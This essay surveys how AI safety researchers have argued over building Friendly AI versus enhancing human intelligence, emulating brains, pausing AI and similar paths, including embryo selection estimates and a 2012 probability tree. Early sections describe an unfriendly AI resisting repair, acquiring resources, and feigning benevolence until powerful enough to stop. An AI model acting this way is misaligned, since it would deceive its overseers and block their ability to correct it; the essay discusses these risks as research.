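# Friendly AI or another path: how safety researchers have disagreed about the way to advanced AI

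## Friendly AI and the paths proposed in its place

Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence, possibly far more capable than people, whose goals reliably lead it to act for humanity's good. The American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term around 2001. Unfriendly AI is a powerful AI without such goals, whether hostile or indifferent to people. For about a decade, most discussion of how humanity might survive superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field) started from the proposal to build a friendly one first.

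Many people who took the danger seriously doubted the Friendly AI proposal. They suggested making people more intelligent first, copying human brains, building AI that only gives advice, leaving the safety problem to AI systems, or not building superintelligence at all. Few of them denied that a reliably benevolent superintelligence would be good, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to achieve, what would arrive before it, and what to do in the meantime.

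### What Yudkowsky meant by friendliness

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term for AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and asked that their actions benefit people and not harm them. The definition covered agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals, from those just able to make such plans to those far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI being less intelligent than the people controlling it, or on its believing something false, because they fail once the AI outgrows them. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could control an advanced AI by force, so safety had to come from the AI's goals.

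In one example from the paper, the AI counts the improvements it has made to itself since a programmer last checked on it. After 50,000 unchecked improvements, the value it assigns to further growth drops from +1000 to −100, and it calls the programmers. Past 51,000, the value falls to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis until they arrive. The AI slows itself down, without any outside control, because it judges that unchecked growth may carry its makers' mistakes forward.

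The word "friendly" described an AI's behaviour without specifying the mechanism that would produce it. A sceptic might ask who decides what counts as friendly, and imagine an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky answered that the example only works because the whole audience already agrees that this outcome is unfriendly. He argued that this shared judgement gives programmers a target, and that an AI that fully understood it would not need a list of prohibitions.

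Yudkowsky (2004) revised the target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposing that the AI work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agree. This is more appealing than writing current values into the machine, since an AI built that way in 1800 might still be defending slavery. But Burden and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, that the proposal never settled how much agreement would be enough.

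### Indifference and speed

These writers worried that a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and pointed instead to competition for scarce resources. People need energy and materials to live, and an AI with almost any other goal could find its own uses for them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard illustration, a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a factory and blocks anyone who interferes, because interference means fewer paperclips. Limiting the goal to one million paperclips doesn't obviously help, because the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and so has a reason to turn the planet into a machine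 for recounting.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent, whatever it wants, will usually get more of it by staying in existence, acquiring resources, improving itself and keeping its goals as they are. In an example from Yudkowsky and colleagues, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. A friendly AI would likewise refuse to rewrite itself into an unfriendly one, but an unfriendly AI would have the same reason to refuse repair. It might even imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop, in which case good behaviour early on is weak evidence of good goals.

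These risks are more alarming because designers may not have years to watch slightly dangerous systems fail. The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to think so in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

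The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into three premises: there will be human-level AI, AI above human level will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each holds only if there is no obstacle, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers was cautious about dates, allowing centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others.

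A separate argument about speed gives much shorter timescales. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … converges on four years. As Chalmers notes, physical limits would keep the speed from becoming infinite, though perhaps not before the machines had far surpassed people. Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 1996 and later dropped it. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues based the case on hardware. They argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may already be enough machines to run many fast copies of the first capable program when it arrives. They conceded that easy improvements might run out first. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at book length how fast an intelligence explosion would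 be. If it is fast, there may be no chance to correct a mistake in the first system's goals.

### What nobody knew

The case for working on friendly AI depended on how hard the work would be, which nobody knew. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected making an AI friendly to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the project, so a careful project would fall only slightly behind a careless one. He based that estimate on the theory in the same 2001 paper, and he has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

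A second argument from 2001 has held up better. Faster computers make brute-force methods practical, so building AI takes less ingenuity, but they don't obviously reduce the ingenuity needed to find a theory of friendliness. So at some point, people who could never have found the theory will be able to build the AI. If that is right, delaying the research gains nothing by itself.

Ten years later, the people involved were still asking basic questions. Participants in a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on these subjects, drew up a list of them, which Muehlhauser (2012) reprinted in *AI Risk and Opportunity*. The questions included how hard it is to create friendly AI and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on it slowly. In the discussion below the post, a researcher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford wrote that friendly AI would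 probably not be ready in time. This researcher thought other methods were less likely to be safe but more likely to be finished, and so worth more. Another commenter couldn't see how a method less likely to work could be worth more.

The puzzle goes away once the chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chance of finishing a design in time by the chance that the finished design is safe. With invented numbers, a design that is 90% likely to be safe if finished, but only 5% likely to be finished in time, has a 4.5% chance of success. One that is 30% likely to be safe and 50% likely to be finished has a 15% chance. Much of the disagreement over paths is about these two probabilities, which nobody had measured by 2012.

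Trying to build friendly AI could also make things worse. Some of the work is dual-use research, meaning that it helps to build unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. Knowing how a mind can rewrite itself and keep its goals is useful even to a builder who has given no thought to what those goals should be. For this reason, one of Muehlhauser's questions was which open problems are safe to discuss in public. One reader feared an almost friendly AI, which might keep people alive in misery, more than an indifferent one, which would leave a dead universe.

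Outside critics objected to the plan's structure. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, compared it to preventing nuclear weapons by being the first to build one and then threatening everybody else. He also thought it wrong in principle for any single agent to decide humanity's fate, however kindly. His alternative was an AI that must raise human intelligence to match its own before each further step of self-improvement. This does not seem to escape the original difficulty, since the AI would have to keep the goal of raising human intelligence, which is itself a stable benevolent goal.

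### The order of technologies, and the list of paths

Even if nobody can say whether friendly AI is feasible, it may still be possible to influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. He proposed it because bans are sometimes broken. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but useless against a technology that can destroy the world after a single breach. Governments and funders can still affect the order of development, for example by getting vaccines and sensors ready before biological weapons spread.

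Bostrom applied the rule to AI and concluded that superintelligence should come early. People would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that nanotechnology might be better first if it matters that the first superintelligence come from a copied human brain, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier. Yudkowsky had reached a similar ordering in 2001 but recommended only speeding up the technology that should come first, which brings benefits without anyone first having to win political power.

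The rule is only as good as the sorting of technologies into protective and dangerous, and for AI the sorting is contested. Brain research that brings copied minds closer may also bring neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular person and so comes with no particular person's motives. Wei Dai's question of 2011, about which direction to nudge the future in, was a question about this sorting. The main answers have been these:

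- Direct work on friendly AI. Researchers find the theory and see that someone builds a friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one.
- Intelligence augmentation, which means raising human intelligence by genetic, medical or technical means. Abler people would then take on the problem.
- Whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as its owner would. The first very powerful minds would start out with human motives.
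- Tool AI, a system that answers, predicts or recommends and leaves the acting to people.
- AI-run safety research. People make early AI systems trustworthy enough to work on the safety of later ones, and at some point give them the main responsibility for it, a step known as the handoff.
- Stopping, by law, treaty or common consent, until someone understands how to proceed safely. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought this close to impossible, because computers would go on improving and bring AI within reach of whoever ignored the ban.

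These paths don't exclude one another. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed both brain emulation and friendly AI as research worth starting, and someone may favour a halt to give augmentation time to work.

### From a small institute to the AI companies

Few people argued over these paths, and most of them worked outside universities. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute first meant to build advanced AI itself and later turned to the dangers of AI built by others, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when. It sold its conference to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, at the end of 2012. ItRenamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to end confusion between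 the two names, as MIRI (2013) announced. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005, was the main academic base. Its staff also studied pandemics and nuclear war, and they were less alarmed about AI than the Singularity Institute, which treated it as the risk that outweighed all others. The Oxford researcher in the discussion under *AI Risk and Opportunity* recalled colleagues giving each step (AI this century, then an intelligence explosion, then disaster) a probability between 20% and 80%, for a total risk of perhaps 10–20%.

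Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, began to outdo older methods in 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wide public in 2014. Burden and colleagues credit the two with drawing talent and money into the field. Much of that talent and money went to the companies building the systems. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, both named safety among their purposes and employed safety researchers alongside the people making the models stronger. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models in 2023. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. A small charity had been choosing what to build in 2001, but twenty years later large companies were building anyway, and anyone who preferred another path had to persuade them or the governments that could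 restrain them.

### From friendliness to alignment

The vocabulary also changed. In the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* (2020), Rob Bensinger of MIRI found that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. He recalled that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had suggested the word, but Russell denied coining the name when another participant asked him. The term took some years to settle. The LessWrong post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it from an essay by Russell in November 2014 to the naming of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, in July 2018.

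Alignment now usually means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. Burden and colleagues define it by the values of "a particular entity", which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Friendliness referred only to humanity, so an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant but not friendly. MIRI's own usage moved towards the broader meaning. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, but in its 2016 agenda it used the word to mean aligned with the operators' interests.

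"Alignment" also covers simpler systems. A company can speak of aligning a chatbot that has no long-range plans, whereas Yudkowsky's term, "Friendly AI", applied only to systems that make plans in the real world, and it had to keep applying however capable they became. Someone who reports progress on alignment may therefore mean that today's models follow instructions better, which leaves open whether a superintelligence would be good for humanity.

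## Enhancing human intelligence first

Intelligence augmentation (enhancement for short) changes the original plan less than the other alternatives to direct work on friendly AI, because people still build a friendly AI in the end, after becoming smarter. Yudkowsky weighed the two routes early in his career and chose AI, for reasons he gave in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Three years later Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, argued for enhancement on LessWrong. Their exchange already included much of what people now say about enhancement, although Yudkowsky has since come to agree with a good part of Dai's view.

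### The bird and the 747

Yudkowsky first asked whether enhanced people could arrive before AI. He argued that, in the extreme case, anyone able to scan a brain into a computer and upgrade it would already have more computing power, and probably better brain science, than it takes to build an AI. He compared the project to inflating a bird to the size of a 747. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, he argued, but enlarging a living bird to do the same job is probably harder and would require understanding flight anyway.

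The comparison is a weaker argument against milder enhancement, within the range of intelligence that people already reach. Yudkowsky objected to this because a drug that takes an average person to an IQ of 140 adds nothing that humanity lacks, and the same money might be better spent finding one of the cleverest people alive and putting them to work on the problem. He argued that only a mind beyond the existing range would change the odds, but that the risk of madness grows as a brain gets further from its evolved design, and a mad enhanced person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He also feared that regulators would refuse the experiments, and noted that even geniuses take years to learn their trade.

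Yudkowsky then argued that if AI is far harder than enhancement, enhanced people will come first whatever today's researchers do, and work on friendly AI will have done no harm. If AI is easier, waiting for enhanced people could be fatal, because somebody else could build an unfriendly AI first. That leaves only a "relatively small region of possibility" in which deliberately not working on friendly AI helps. He was not very confident that friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and said he might switch jobs if a good enough enhancement technique turned up.

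The argument depends on friendly AI research being harmless if it turns out to be unnecessary, and Dai denied that it was.

### Two thresholds

Dai (2011), in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, assumed that humanity will sooner or later want a friendly superintelligence, because without one an unfriendly one will probably arise, or civilisation will collapse, at some point in the very long future. That leaves the question of who should build it. Dai's case for making better builders first goes roughly like this:

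1. Below some minimum level of intelligence, people have a negligible chance of building a friendly AI.
2. That minimum is higher than the one for building an unfriendly AI.
3. People today seem at best just barely able to build an unfriendly superintelligence.
4. So people today will probably fail to build a friendly one, even with unlimited money, and may build or help to build an unfriendly one in the attempt.
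5. There are known ways to produce many more geniuses.
6. So it is better to invest in those, and to try to delay AI until the geniuses have grown up.

Premise 2 is hard to reject outright, since a friendly AI needs everything that makes an AI powerful and also the right goals. Dai suggested it would be surprising if the two thresholds were the same. Premise 2 doesn't specify how far apart they are, though, and step 4 requires a wide gap.

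One commenter disputed premise 3, arguing that the past five centuries had produced probability theory, utility theory and a formal theory of causation, so people with another five centuries to work seemed well above the threshold for building AI. Dai replied that the relevant period was a hundred years at most. If AI takes longer than that, he said, enhanced or copied people will arrive first without any special effort, so there is no decision to make. The commenter found the claim much more plausible with that limit.

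One objector to Premise 1 argued that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, so the same species could invent both windmills and space shuttles. Dai wondered whether a somewhat less intelligent humanity would have invented windmills but never shuttles, because windmills need only mechanical intuition and trial and error, whereas shuttles need higher mathematics. The objector thought such people would still build shuttles, only much more slowly, if they came up with scientific institutions and avoided collapse.

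This exchange makes the threshold more a matter of how fast people can work. People of a given ability would take longer to build friendly AI than unfriendly AI, and more intelligent people could build either one sooner. Dai's conclusion still holds if the deadline is near enough, but it then depends on timing as much as on ability.

Another objection was also about timing. It held that economic and political pressure would produce an unfriendly AI within a few decades, too soon for a more intelligent generation to help. Dai answered that friendly AI would probably be too late as well. It is at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, so if unfriendly AI turns out to be easy, the people working on friendly AI will still be behind. The difficulty of enhancing human intelligence doesn't depend on the difficulty of AI, so enhancement has at least some chance of arriving first. This argument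 is correct but incomplete, because enhancement can be slow for its own reasons, and most forms of it require waiting for children to grow up.

### The risk curve

Dai also thought it safe to assume that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases. People of low ability can't build an AI. More capable people can build one but can't control what it wants. The most capable either build a friendly AI or see that they can't and don't build one.

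If people are only just able to build an unfriendly AI, as premise 3 has it, they are on the rising side of this curve or near its top, and a modest increase in ability could make things worse. Dai had in mind a much larger increase, to the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with an IQ of 180 or more. Dai expected such people to find the extra work of making an AI friendly less daunting, and so to be less tempted to skip it. A sceptic asked for evidence that, if they built an AI at all, it would be even twice as likely to be friendly. Dai offered none, but replied that if the attempt were still too dangerous for them, they would notice and look for a more indirect route, such as an even more capable generation.

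The same curve complicates a more recent argument for enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), a blogger who once worked on alignment and now works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), uses a test from Bostrom to consider whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. tsvibt says it would not, and that it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the best one, so making people more intelligent probably reduces the danger. But on the rising side of an inverted U, making people less intelligent does reduce the danger, so tsvibt's answer assumes that humanity is past the peak. When a reader asked about politicians, Yudkowsky (2013) gave the opposite answer in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, writing that dumber ones would help if all they did was slow growth or cut science funding.

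tsvibt has better arguments than this test. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient takes knowledge of where to cut and what to do next. Good outcomes generally need more ideas than bad ones, and this is worse when a failure leaves nobody to try again, because then people have to work the answer out in advance. Extra brainpower should therefore help the careful more than the careless. tsvibt also expects abler AI researchers to grasp the danger sooner, as someone at ease with exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. Clever people deceive themselves too, but tsvibt thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more vivid to them.

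The follow-up, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons to expect the reverse, some of which tsvibt doesn't believe. Enhancement most speeds up work that is held back by a lack of difficult ideas. Blue-sky research into new kinds of AI is work of this kind, and governments would find it the hardest research to regulate because it needs neither large data centres nor large budgets. Regulation is mostly held back by other things: the need to explain the danger to people, give them time to take it in, and find room on politicians' agendas. So AI research might gain more from enhancement than the institutions meant to restrain it do, and eventually advance too fast for them to control. Even if alignment research gains as well, AI may still become dangerous before alignment is solved, and do so sooner.

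tsvibt's list also includes an observation, which deserves more weight than the speculation around it. Able young people have gone on joining the AI companies through years of public warnings, drawn by money and status. That is evidence against the idea that intelligence brings caution with it, at least at the levels of intelligence now available. One commenter on Dai's post had already made the general point: getting very clever people to work on reducing AI risk is an alignment problem in its own right.

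### Diversion and leaks

In reply to the "small region" argument, Dai said that friendly AI research has drawbacks even when it isn't needed. Yudkowsky considered the cases where AI is far harder than enhancement and where it is easier, but not the case where unfriendly AI and enhancement are about equally hard and friendly AI is much harder. In that case, a friendly AI project would take people and money away from enhancement, which might otherwise have come first, and spend them on something that wouldn't be ready in time.

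Dai listed several ways in which trying to build Friendly AI may also make unfriendly AI more likely. The attempt gives competitive people a reason to build their own AI. Unless the project's security is nearly perfect, its ideas and code will leak to builders who care less about friendliness. The project might itself produce an unfriendly AI by mistake. And it is awkward to campaign for slowing AI down while trying to build one.

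One participant in the discussion proposed that researchers limit themselves to subjects that help only with friendliness. These would include metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether they can be true) and the study of how philosophical questions get answered. Logical uncertainty (reasoning about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out) would not qualify, because any capable AI needs it. Decision theory had the same problem to a lesser degree. The alternative was to work on everything and keep the dangerous part secret, but the proposer doubted that the researchers could keep secrets well enough.

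Later events fit Dai's worry about competition better than the worry about leaks. Although their founders were concerned about safety, OpenAI and Anthropic became leading builders of advanced AI. But their neural networks seem to draw very little on the Singularity Institute's theoretical work.

Justin Shovelain had also argued for augmentation first, in a document he circulated to about two dozen people. Dai reported that most of them agreed or nearly agreed, and was surprised that so few people had defended the opposite view. This is weak evidence about which should come first, since Shovelain had picked the readers and the document was an unpublished draft, but it suggests that Yudkowsky's ordering was less popular among people close to the subject than one would expect from the institute's plans.

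### Muehlhauser's answer

Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran MIRI, responded to the case for augmentation in 2013, working partly from Shovelain's old notes. He put numbers on the two-thresholds argument, saying that friendly AI might require a large team of people with IQs above 200, while a field of people with IQs between 130 and 170 might manage unfriendly AI with a few more decades, plenty of computing power, and trial and error. He doubted this argument because he thought people in the lower range could work out friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against unfriendly AI.

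If they failed, Muehlhauser expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves with IQ beyond about 140. As a warning, he mentioned high-IQ acquaintances who would be content with an AI that simply maximised complexity. His evidence was thin, and he admitted he had written quickly. He cited a study to suggest that atheism, which he treated as a sign of clear thinking, keeps rising above an IQ of 140. When a reader asked where the study showed this, he conceded that it only found the most eminent scientists to be more atheistic than other scientists, and said he had other reasons for thinking the eminent scientists had higher IQs.

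Muehlhauser and Dai disagree less than it seems. Muehlhauser's figure of 50 to 150 years applies only if there is no race, while Dai's whole argument was about a world that has one. Both positions imply that ordinary clever people will probably be too late. They differ over whether greater intelligence would provide what those people lack. A commenter suggested a more useful way to compare teams, by asking how often a team is right when it believes it has built a friendly AI, and whether that rate rises with the team's ability. Nobody in the discussion had data on this.

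Muehlhauser also considered enhancing only friendly AI researchers, but thought this would be very hard to arrange. The one case he could imagine was a technique with a serious side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, which only the most committed would accept. Otherwise everybody would get it, and economic growth, science, and AI would all speed up. He regarded this as the most important consideration, and to his regret it inclined him against enhancement.

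### Whether slower growth helps

The view that slower economic growth is better for safety came from Yudkowsky. Katja Grace's *Economic Growth and Parallelization of Work* sets out his reasoning. Safety research depends on insights that build on one another, so ten times the people don't make it go ten times faster. AI research is easier to divide up and gains more from raw computing power. A richer world has more researchers and more computers, which speeds up the arrival of advanced AI more than the safety work that needs to be finished first.

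Dai supported a version of this in the comments with invented numbers. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that each year the world does 10 units of work on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI. Unfriendly AI then arrives after 100 years in a stagnant economy, but after about 35 years if both efforts grow by 5% a year.

In both of Dai's worlds, the friendly AI researchers have finished only about 100 of their 2,000 units by the deadline, so economic growth doesn't change their relative position. But the stagnant world leaves more calendar time for something else to change. Yudkowsky suggested this could be the movement of people concerned about AI, which was then growing faster than the economy. On Dai's figures, friendly AI work would have to grow by nearly 5% a year to finish first in the stagnant world, and by roughly 17% a year in the growing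 one. Another commenter pointed out that the stagnant world's advantage shrinks if the movement's growth depends on a healthy economy.

The researcher Paul Christiano objected that the argument rests on a long chain of claims, including that the future turns mainly on whether AI is friendly, that AI will come fairly soon, and that success depends on having a theory of stable goals. Christiano thought the whole chain too improbable for the effect it described to be the main effect of economic progress. Yudkowsky gave odds of between two and four to one in favor of a central link, that friendly AI contains problems that need deep insight and are hard to divide up. Another reader noted that research is a tiny part of the economy, and that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth while speeding up military technology. Yudkowsky agreed that almost anything could outweigh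 the effect.

The argument also applies less well to enhancement than Muehlhauser supposed. Ordinary growth mostly adds people and machines. If safety research is slow because each insight depends on the one before it, more people don't help much, but the more capable people that enhancement would produce might, since they could reach each insight sooner.

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, which included a passage headed "Competent humans first, please", Bostrom wrote that enhanced people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake humanity sooner. He did not expect enhancement to let people keep up with machines, because the physical limits on a computer are far higher than those on any brain. He still favoured it, because he thought it better on balance for more competent people to oversee the change, even if it came somewhat sooner. He wanted better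 institutions as well as better genes, which partly answers Muehlhauser's complaint about wisdom.

### Cloning and embryo selection

Dai named cloning and embryo selection as known ways of producing geniuses. In 2012 Dai estimated that 10,000 clones of von Neumann would cost $100 billion, at $10 million each. That was about a quarter of one percent of the world's annual output and comparable to the cost of the Apollo programme. A government could do it, and Dai thought people who took superintelligence seriously should at least lobby one to try.

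The replies were discouraging. Nobody could clone a human being, and the method that produced Dolly the sheep would cause many miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success. Clones would also be less intelligent than the original on average, because someone who is one in a billion has been lucky in upbringing and chance development as well as in genes. One commenter calculated that if genes account for half the variation in intelligence, the average clone would be about one in 500, or an IQ in the low 140s. Yudkowsky's 2008 objection therefore applies again, since the world already has plenty of people like that.

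Embryo selection has got further, and companies now sell it. Couples who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory reads the DNA of each and computes a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. How much the couple can expect to gain by implanting the highest scorer follows from a short formula:

gain ≈ k × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains, and the division by two accounts for siblings differing less genetically than strangers do. The factor k is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of several random draws lies on average. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and 1.87 for twenty.

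*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern's cost-benefit analysis based on the genetics of 2016 and 2017, assumed a genetic score that explains 33% of the variation in intelligence and put the upper bound on the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at about 9 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's sceptical essay, simulated 100,000 families and got about 6 points, which by the formula corresponds to a score that explains about 13% of the variation. Choosing from twenty embryos instead of ten adds little more than one point. These figures are all predictions from genetic data, and nobody has yet followed selected children to adulthood and tested them.

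The sceptical essay points out that a person who takes the same IQ test twice, a month apart, typically gets scores 8 points apart. That makes a 6-point gain look very small for a single family, but the comparison is misleading for a population, because test errors cancel out across many people while the gain does not. If everyone in a generation gained 6 points, people with IQs above 160 would become about five times as common, assuming the usual bell curve holds that far from the average. But only children whose parents use IVF and choose embryos by predicted IQ would contribute to the shift.

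Many of those parents will choose an embryo for something other than intelligence. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the companies, describes Genomic Prediction's overall health score and Herasight's longevity index. Herasight says that most customers gain one to four years of healthy life. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents don't just take the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and the trade-offs between intelligence and health.

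Parents also have difficulty knowing what they are buying. In Live Science (2026), a Princeton researcher objected that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before it is used on embryos, that little forces companies to disclose the studies behind their products, and that misleading advertising has few consequences.

### Stronger methods

For AI safety, tsvibt is interested in gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. Choosing among embryos once won't achieve this, because even with Gwern's upper-bound score, a 30-point gain would take more than a million embryos according to the formula.

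In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement, tsvibt describes a route to larger gains. The first step is to make eggs and sperm from other cells in the laboratory, which removes the limit set by the number of eggs a woman can supply. Researchers could then pick the best embryo, grow eggs or sperm from its cells, combine them with others and select again, repeating this for several generations before anybody is born. If each round added about 6 points, five rounds would add about 30. Other possibilities are to select individual chromosomes or to edit the DNA repeatedly.

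tsvibt thinks the genetic data is already good enough and that most of the remaining work is in stem-cell biology, where researchers can test their methods on animals. Fertility clinics and disease prevention supply money for the same techniques. Anomaly is more reserved about editing. Changing many places in the genome at once "may be quite a few years away", he said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, and he expects selection to do most of the practical work in the next phase. His company sells selection, so he has an interest in that forecast, as tsvibt has in a hopeful one about the rest.

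Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and tsvibt would switch to it given a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, tsvibt expects it to take decades too. Researchers can study billions of living people to learn which genes go with intelligence, but they have no comparable record of which changes to an adult brain would raise it. Each experiment might take a year and yield one data point. Animals are little help because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over to people. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of childhood, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier hinder most treatments.

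### Two decades to a researcher

A commenter on *New cause area*, a post proposing that donors fund enhancement, identified the main difficulty, which is that an enhanced child born today will not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. That would be 2046 to 2051 at the earliest, and later for the stronger methods, which don't exist yet. If Dai's programme had started in 2011, its first children would now be about fourteen.

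Forecasts of human-level AI, by contrast, have moved earlier. In 2014 Bostrom cited a survey in which leading researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, which would have given a child born in 2014 time to grow up and do some work first. In *The Problem*, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. If that is right, children with enhanced intelligence will probably grow up too late to help unless something delays AI.

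tsvibt concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AI capable of taking over the world comes within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be very confident of this. Today's systems, on this view, owe most of their skill to imitating what people have written, and still learn from far more examples than a person needs. That argument loses force each time a system produces something that nobody had demonstrated to it.

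A second argument holds even for people who expect AI fairly soon. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and that extra effort now would let enhanced people make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The effort then helps if AI would have arrived between years 40 and 50.

| Yearly chance that AI arrives | No AI after 25 years | No AI after 40 years | AI arrives between years 40 and 50 |
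|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 1.5% | 1% |

tsvibt considers even one percentage point of extinction risk well worth the money, particularly when so few people work on enhancement. Would you rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety, the *FAQ* asks, or the third one speeding this up?

The sum is correct, but the last column is an upper bound, because it assumes that the enhanced generation is certain to succeed and that work done now can save a full ten years. If that generation's chance of success were one in five, the 5% would become 1% and the 1% would become 0.2%. A fixed yearly chance of AI arriving also leaves a good deal of probability in distant decades, where someone who expects AI by the early 2030s would put much less. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt and a commenter were really disagreeing about when AI will come. The commenter thought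 enhancement will clearly be far slower than superintelligence. tsvibt rejected this, citing a substantial chance that there is time and the possibility that brain implants or signalling molecules might work faster than genes.

Dai and Yudkowsky, who began the exchange, now favour human enhancement together with a halt to AI. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum describes Dai's plan A as an AI pause plus human intelligence enhancement. In 2008, Yudkowsky was unwilling to rely entirely on biological enhancement arriving before advanced AI. He now calls enhancement a main way out, provided people have delayed AI long enough to use it. In a 2023 interview, he doubted there would be time for genetically engineered children and hoped some other way of making people smarter would work sooner.

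## Comparing the paths with a probability tree

In a 2012 post, a year before he came out against enhancement, Muehlhauser tried to include all the paths in one calculation. He drew a probability tree, a diagram that divides the future into possible events and gives each a probability.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Strategic research on AI risk*, took his precedent from nuclear engineering. He pointed to Norman Rasmussen's safety study of nuclear power plants, which anticipated several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed. One reader asked how a policymaker could have known beforehand to listen to Rasmussen rather than someone else. Another credited Rasmussen's method, which combined historical failure rates for a reactor's parts into a rate for the whole reactor. If that is right, the precedent is less encouraging for AI, because there are no historical failure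 rates for superintelligences.

### The 2012 tree

Muehlhauser's tree starts from the question of which transformative event comes first. It has five answers, and exactly one of them must happen:

- friendly AI: 0.01
- unfriendly AI: 0.52
- whole brain emulation: 0.07
- doom, meaning a catastrophe from some other source: 0.35
- something else: 0.05

He offered the numbers only as an illustration, but they were close to his own outlook. In a related discussion, he wrote, "Right now I expect to fail."

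Further branches after each event could show, for example, how a world with emulations might turn out. Branches before the events could show what makes one more likely than another to come first. If the tree had hundreds of branches, software could vary one number at a time to find which numbers most affect the result.

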